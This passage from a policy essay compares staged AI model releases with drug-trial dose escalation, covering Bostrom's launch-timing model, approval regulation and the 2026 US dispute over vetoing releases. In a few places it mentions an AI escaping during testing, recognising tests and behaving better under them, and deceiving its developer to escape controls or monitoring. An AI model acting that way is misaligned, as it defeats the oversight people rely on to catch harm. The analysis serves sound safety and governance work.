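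The paper's model allows for catastrophes, but it assumes that harm to others is always proportional to the number of users. A test on 1% of households does 1% of the harm, which is the same as setting r to zero in the worked example. The recommendation is therefore convincing for fraud or political polarisation, but much less so for a system that could escape during the test.

Other models differ mainly in how people learn about the risk. In Acemoglu and Lensman's 2024 model, as Guerreiro and colleagues summarise it, society learns about the risk of disaster as time passes, whether or not it adopts the technology. This favours slow adoption, because waiting provides evidence without exposing anyone to the risk. In a model by Gans from the same year, people learn by using the technology, so they learn nothing by waiting. This can justify faster adoption if people can reverse it.

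Researchers can learn how to monitor an AI model without releasing it, but they need real users to find out what people will do with it. A developer that proposes to delay a release should say what kind of evidence it expects to gather in the meantime, since waiting for evidence that only users can provide would be pointless.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) study regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products on limited numbers of customers under supervision. They find that a limit that changes over time is still the best policy even when the regulator does not know how companies learn from their tests. Theirs is the economic model closest to dose escalation. A regulator might allow 1,000 users at first, then 10,000 if the results were good, without committing to the second number at the start.

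A limited test is harder to justify when a catastrophe follows its trigger only after a delay, a problem that Liski and Salanié model. In the worked example, suppose half of harmful systems show harm within 30 days, half of the rest in the next 30 days, and so on, and the test catches 80% of those that show harm while it runs. A 14-day test would catch only 22% of harmful systems, far below the 56% needed. A 60-day test would catch 60%, which is barely enough even if the longer wait had no further downside.

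### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the largest possible release, the launch of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He compares the launch to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people now die every day. A superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so delaying it could also mean more deaths.

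His simplest model compares an immediate launch with none at all. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

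Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting carries a 2.5% chance of dying from something else. His solution for the best launch date amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the death rate before launch (1/40 a year), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, k is 0.105 and the answer is a risk of 18.6%. At about that risk, another year of research would lower it by only about two percentage points, which no longer makes up for the people who would die waiting.

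The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
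| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow safety progress can be a reason to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk only slightly. With safety progress of 1% a year, launching immediately is optimal in the model even if there is a 50% chance that everyone dies.

For someone who starts from a 50% risk and expects slow progress, the recommendation not to wait depends heavily on other assumptions. When Bostrom values a year of life 3% less for each year it lies in the future, the recommended wait rises from zero to 29.1 years. If he then assumes that life after launch would be twice as good, it returns to zero. If he also assumes that extra years matter less to people who already have many, it becomes 4.4 years. These assumptions are all reasonable, so the model can't settle how long such a person should wait.

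### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. A starting risk of 20% would fall to about 14% in the first 0.3 years and about 10% by the end of the next year, but would still be about 8% five years later.

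Bostrom therefore concludes that the best time to pause is just after the system becomes available, and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In this scenario, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

The three pauses end exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops. The model therefore supports pausing while research is fast, but it is not independent evidence that a year or so is enough. If the productive period lasted four years, the recommended pause could be much longer.

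In another version, nobody knows the initial risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%, and the probability that it fails equals its current risk. A test will therefore usually expose an 80% risk, but it does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

Even this crude test is informative. A pass on the first day would lower researchers' estimate of the risk from an average of 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%.

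The best plan is then to base the launch date on test results, for example by launching after enough passes and waiting after failures. In the scenario above, the average wait under this plan is 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Compared with the best fixed date, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a second scenario with faster progress later on, testing shortens the wait by about two years and slightly raises the risk at launch. Testing makes people better off on average in both scenarios, but by less than 4%. Bostrom attributes the small gain partly to the assumed tests being infrequent and insensitive.

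As in Bostrom's model, investigators in a dose-escalation trial decide in advance how they will respond to each result. But the tests in his model can't cause a catastrophe, and the system can't recognise a test and behave better during it. Testing would be less valuable if either could happen.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people alive today. He leaves future generations for later work and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He considers people's concern for their grandchildren, but thinks younger people's concern for older relatives, who have less time to wait, roughly offsets it.

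Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this argument leaves out future generations, whom many people also care about. He adds that the model replaces what people want with a calculation of their well-being. He suspects most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and argues that nobody should take such a gamble unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. The medical comparison is weakest here, because nobody could opt out of this launch the way a heart patient can refuse surgery.

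Some readers who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought its model should also include outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. Others doubted that superintelligence would extend everyone's life, or thought that medicine might extend lives without it. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait, and tests a case in which death rates fall sharply before launch. But he does not estimate how likely such a fall is, and that likelihood matters a great deal to someone aged 30.

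One commenter pointed out that in Bostrom's simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is as bad as the certainty of killing 97% of people, if the survivors get the same long lives. The first is worse for anyone who cares about humanity's future, because it would probably leave no survivors, though most people would find the second monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable.

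Another reader reran the timing model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. People alive today would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

Future generations can also enter the calculation directly. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of launching against the background risk of some other catastrophe. By Bostrom's account, this model recommends launching when the chance of success is growing no faster than the background risk is eating into it. If h is the yearly background risk and a successful launch would end it, humanity should launch once the risk has fallen to:

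h ÷ (h + k)

Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, and the risk from the launch starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year as safety improves. The launch should then wait 29 years, until its risk is below 0.94%. If the background risk were 1% a year, the wait would be about 8 years. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the wait in Bostrom's basic model is 8 months.

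The difference arises because ordinary deaths, which weigh so heavily against waiting in Bostrom's model, do not end humanity. On a person-affecting view, a 2.5% yearly chance of dying counts much like a 2.5% chance of extinction. Someone who gives future generations even modest weight should therefore favour much longer waits than those in Bostrom's tables, unless other threats to humanity are also large. But they need not demand zero risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

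### Delaying while rivals continue

So far, nobody else has been able to release a similar system during the wait. In the worked example, suppose there is a probability s that a rival releases an identical, untested system to everyone before the test ends, and that a second release would then make no further difference. Testing first is worth:

0.464 × (1 − s) − 1.1 × s

At s = 50%, testing first is worth about −0.32, which is poor but better than the −1.1 from releasing immediately. Competition reduces the value of the test, but it doesn't make an untested release any better for society.

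A developer might still argue for releasing first because its system is safer than its rival's. Suppose its system has a 5% chance of being harmful and the rival's has a 20% chance. Releasing now is worth −0.05, testing first is worth +0.71 if the rival stays out, and the rival's release is worth −3.2. If releasing now would keep the rival's system off the market, then releasing now is the better choice once s, the chance that the rival releases during the test, exceeds about 19%.

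Releasing early to preempt a less safe rival helps only if the rival then withholds its own system. Companies rarely cancel a product because a competitor launched first, and the rival may hurry to catch up. If the rival releases anyway, the early release just adds another untested system. The developer is also a poor judge of whether its own system is safer, since it earns more by believing so.

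Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. The lead also limits how long the pause can be useful. He estimates current leads at a few months, which leaves time for a test of several weeks but not for the multi-year waits in his tables.

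A government or international agreement could allow a longer pause, but Bostrom lists several ways it could backfire. Development might move to less careful companies or into secret military programmes. Computing hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced more suddenly afterwards. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

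A developer acting alone can achieve more by publishing what its test finds. After the Rennes volunteers fell ill, another company's trial of a similar drug stopped for most of 2016. A serious fault in one AI model may also exist in competing models, and evidence of it could persuade rival developers to stop, or give a government grounds to make them stop. This works only if the developer reports the fault before its rivals release their models.

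## Who should authorise the next stage

In a drug trial, several parties must agree before the first person receives a dose, and most of them can halt at least part of the trial on their own. AI developers mostly authorise their own releases. In 2026 the US government began to intervene without a settled procedure, which started a dispute over who should have the power to block a model.

### Who can stop a drug trial

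The sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, pays for the trial, but the investigators who treat participants are normally doctors at hospitals or clinics. In the United States, the ethics committee must include someone from outside the institution and someone whose main concerns are not scientific.

| | Main task | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Writes the protocol and reports serious reactions | Can end the whole trial |
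| Investigator | Treats and watches participants at one site | Can withhold a dose or halt work at that site |
| Ethics committee | Reviews the risks and what participants are told | Can withdraw approval at the sites it oversees |
| Data monitoring board | Compares results between groups during the trial | Usually advises the sponsor to stop |
| Regulator | Decides whether the trial may begin | Can order a halt |

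Many large trials have a monitoring board, but most small early ones do not. Someone has to compare the drug and placebo groups while the trial is running, and a board does this because the sponsor's staff might run the trial differently if they knew which group was doing better. In the trial that exposed rofecoxib's harm, the board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck, the sponsor, followed its advice.

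Dividing authority among the sponsor, the ethics committee and the regulator protects participants from a sponsor with money at stake and from any one reviewer's mistakes. If each missed 30% of dangerous plans and their mistakes were independent, only 2.7% of dangerous plans would get past all three. But if each also wrongly rejected 5% of sound plans, together they would block about 14% of them.

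Reviewers often make the same mistakes because they work from the same documents. The regulator and the ethics committee both reviewed TeGenero's plan for TGN1412, and neither questioned the ten-minute gap between dosing one volunteer and the next. The people running the trial at Rennes could have withheld the sixth dose, but they kept to the schedule.

The division can also fail when one party controls the information. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA found that researchers had treated him even though his ammonia level was above the protocol's limit, and that they had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. The director of the institute running the trial had founded a company with a financial interest in the research. The FDA could have stopped the trial,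 but it relied on the researchers to report any reasons to do so.

Regulators lose much of their influence once a drug is on sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

An AI developer usually acts as sponsor, investigator and monitoring board at once. Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute can publish a worrying result but have no power to halt a release. A developer could cheaply improve this arrangement by giving a small outside board access to the incident records from a limited preview. The board would advise on the next access step, and the developer would have to publish its reasons if it went ahead against that advice.

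### Approval regulation and its conditions

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. A firm could report a bad result and carry on if the regulator had no veto, and the regulator would have little evidence on which to base a veto if it didn't require tests.

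The system also gives drug companies a lasting reason to cooperate with the FDA rather than mislead it, because they will need its approval for later drugs. This incentive should be even stronger for an AI developer that releases a frontier model every few weeks.

Approval regulation works for drugs partly because the product is easy to identify. A molecule stays the same from one patient to the next, so the regulator can combine results from thousands of patients. An AI model changes when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often than GPT-5.5, and a regulator would have to decide whether that made it a new product. Reviews would never end if every change needed approval, but if no change did, approval of a well-guarded model would also cover a version without safeguards.

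An abandoned drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but a thief could steal and use a model that its developer never released. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run.

The firms are easier to identify because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, though cheaper methods could change that. Carpenter and Ezell point out that other companies often build the products people use, and their choices about monitoring and safeguards affect the risk. These companies usually know less about the model than its developer does, so they are poorly placed to test it.

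Risk is the hardest condition to meet. Drug regulators know that many medicines damage the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and estimate its probability. Nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong with AI, let alone the probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI to bank stress tests, which before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They also warn against the opposite mistake, a regulator imposing the strictest possible rule because someone has imagined a catastrophe.

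A regulator also has to know that tests are taking place. The FDA, the hospitals and usually outside statisticians know about a drug trial, but an AI developer can test a model privately and keep no detailed record.

Finally, the regulator must be able to detect unapproved development. A drug is hard to sell widely in secret because doctors have to prescribe it and insurers have to pay for it. A large training run is hard to hide from the data centre that supplies the computing power, and the data centre could report it. A developer might still move to a country with weaker rules, but countries do not always compete to have the weakest rules. When European drug regulation was looser than American regulation, Europe moved towards the stricter standard.

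Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation of frontier AI may not yet exist. They see the biggest obstacles as enforcement and the lack of large samples and well-defined risks. Both could ease with experience, since the FDA's powers took decades to develop.

*Certified Safe* (2024) traces one of the FDA's main advances to a mass poisoning in 1937. An American company had checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from disasters is a poor plan if society cannot recover from the first serious AI disaster.

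Some conditions look better than they did in 2024. Evaluators now have demanding hacking tests, such as Zero Energy, that distinguish one generation of models from the next. They are much less able to measure whether a model would act against its developer, because the model may recognise the test.

### Authorising a model before it exists

*Certified Safe* tries to design around these difficulties by starting before training. It adapts the process that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft:

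1. A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold applies for permission. It describes the model, the timetable, the expected growth in capability and the security measures.
2. While the regulator monitors training, it lists the requirements for release, and the developer proposes experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. The developer runs the experiments after training, and the regulator checks the results.
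4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that states how the developer may release it and what it must monitor afterwards.

The scheme makes development and testing easier to observe. The card could define the product and authorise a single access step. For example, one card might allow 10,000 vetted customers to use the model without internet access, and the developer would need another before opening it to the public.

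Measuring risk remains a problem. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that regulators would need a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments for each, neither of which exists. It also lists unapproved use inside the company as a challenge, which is a serious gap because the Hugging Face hack happened during internal testing.

The report supports its choice of the FAA by citing two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out crashes abroad of aircraft the FAA had certified, including two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for that aircraft. A regulator can lose much of the benefit of its independence when it relies on a company's staff to check the company's product.

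### The American dispute of 2026

In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a possible executive order on new AI models. Models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the technology industry and others in the White House objected.

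The draft order was much weaker than Hassett's comparison suggested. Tech Policy Press notes that it let AI companies choose whether to take part. Fortune reported that President Trump still cancelled the signing planned for 21 May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead in AI.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that directs officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and can work with it to choose those partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier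 version of AI executive order* (2026).

The order describes something close to a staged release, in which the government sees a model before trusted partners do. But it does not state what result would allow a model to move from one group to the next. It also says that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence.

Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 beyond its limited preview. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this formalised government approval. Yet three days earlier, PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) had reported that the departing adviser Sriram Krishnan had ruled out formal licensing. In practice, the government could veto a release but did not require tests, and approval regulation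 involves both.

Outsiders could not see the standard either. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had not published it by 10 September. Officials had also drafted a plan for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. They shelved it after executives including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called Trump to object, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI大佬白呼吁了？* (2026), which cites Wired.

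On 29 September the administration announced an accord with six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a report that the companies agreed in December to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

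These auditors could become something like a trial's monitoring board if they can see raw test results and publish their disagreements with the company. They will have little authority if the company can replace them after an unwelcome report.

Some developers have asked for binding rules. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written after the June order, proposes regulation modelled on the FAA. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release if it found an unacceptable risk in one of those areas, subject to protections against political favouritism. OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluation before deployment, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules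 before it adjourns* (2026).

### The arguments over a mandatory veto

The centre-left think tank Third Way supports mandatory vetting. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that companies can withdraw from voluntary tests at any time, which Americans would not accept for medicines or nuclear power. He also objects that the government halted Fable 5 after a report from another company, without a systematic evaluation. He thinks GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, but the government treated it very differently.

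Sexton's proposed system would give trusted defenders access first, explain its decisions as openly as possible and put a time limit on any decision to block a model. He argues that this would not give the government a new veto, because it already has one.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in *Out of Control*, a newsletter critical of AI licensing, opposes requiring approval for AI because it argues that excessive caution leads to deaths. It cites estimates that the FDA's slow approval of beta blockers, a type of heart drug, led to thousands of deaths a year. Drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas a model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. Large companies can afford lawyers and long delays, but start-ups and university laboratories often can't. The article adds that requiring approval for software that generates speech may violate the First Amendment.

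The strongest objection is that review causes delay. A 90-day review would last longer than the usual gap between a leading developer's frontier models. A 30-day review that ran alongside the developer's own tests would add much less delay.

Narrow rules would reduce the other problems. A compute threshold would exempt most start-ups, though not one that trained a frontier model. Blocking a model because it can break into hospital computers raises a weaker free-speech objection than blocking it for its political opinions. American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the release of a model, so a broad licensing law would face a serious legal challenge.

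The libertarian Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval too, but thinks the informal system may be worse. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. He argues that a licensing law would at least tie decisions to specific risks and let companies appeal. He fears that any administration with power over releases could punish companies it dislikes.

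Londoño and Sexton both want Congress to replace the current arrangement with a law, but they disagree about how much the law should control. Their shared objection to the Fable 5 halt is persuasive. A power to block releases should come with published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal.

It would also need competent evaluators. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests models, has a budget of $15 million. Schons assumed that a fairly capable attacker would spend $1 million on each attempt to misuse a model. At that rate, CAISI's entire budget would pay for 15 attempts. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year.

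The alternative is to license private auditors. They could move faster than an agency and would be more independent of the White House, but developers would pay them, and Sexton warns that they might become rubber stamps. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning auditors to developers and paying the auditors from a fee charged to all developers, so that an auditor would not lose a client by being strict.

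### What the law requires

Three states have laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Amodei describes all three as transparency laws. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

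The reporting rules cover some early warnings as well as actual harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring. Similarly, a drug regulator would want to know about abnormal liver tests before any patient developed liver failure.

None of these duties requires a developer to pass a test or wait for permission before widening access. California's law comes closest, because a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment by the time it releases a new frontier model, but the law doesn't require a particular result. The state can also fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, so it can enforce a promise in that framework to delay a release until certain safeguards work. The developer can still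 rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons.

Congress is considering stronger rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place:

| Bill | Who tests | What a release depends on |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval |
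| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Meeting federal safety standards |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standard |

The MONITOR Act is the clearest example of approval regulation. The SAFE AI Act covers more of a model's life, because evaluators would test the model both before the company used it internally and before release. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. This is the closest any of the bills comes to limiting the size of a dose increase, though CAISI would first need a usable measure of capability.

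The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace of early 2026, a leading developer would release about 11 frontier models in that time.
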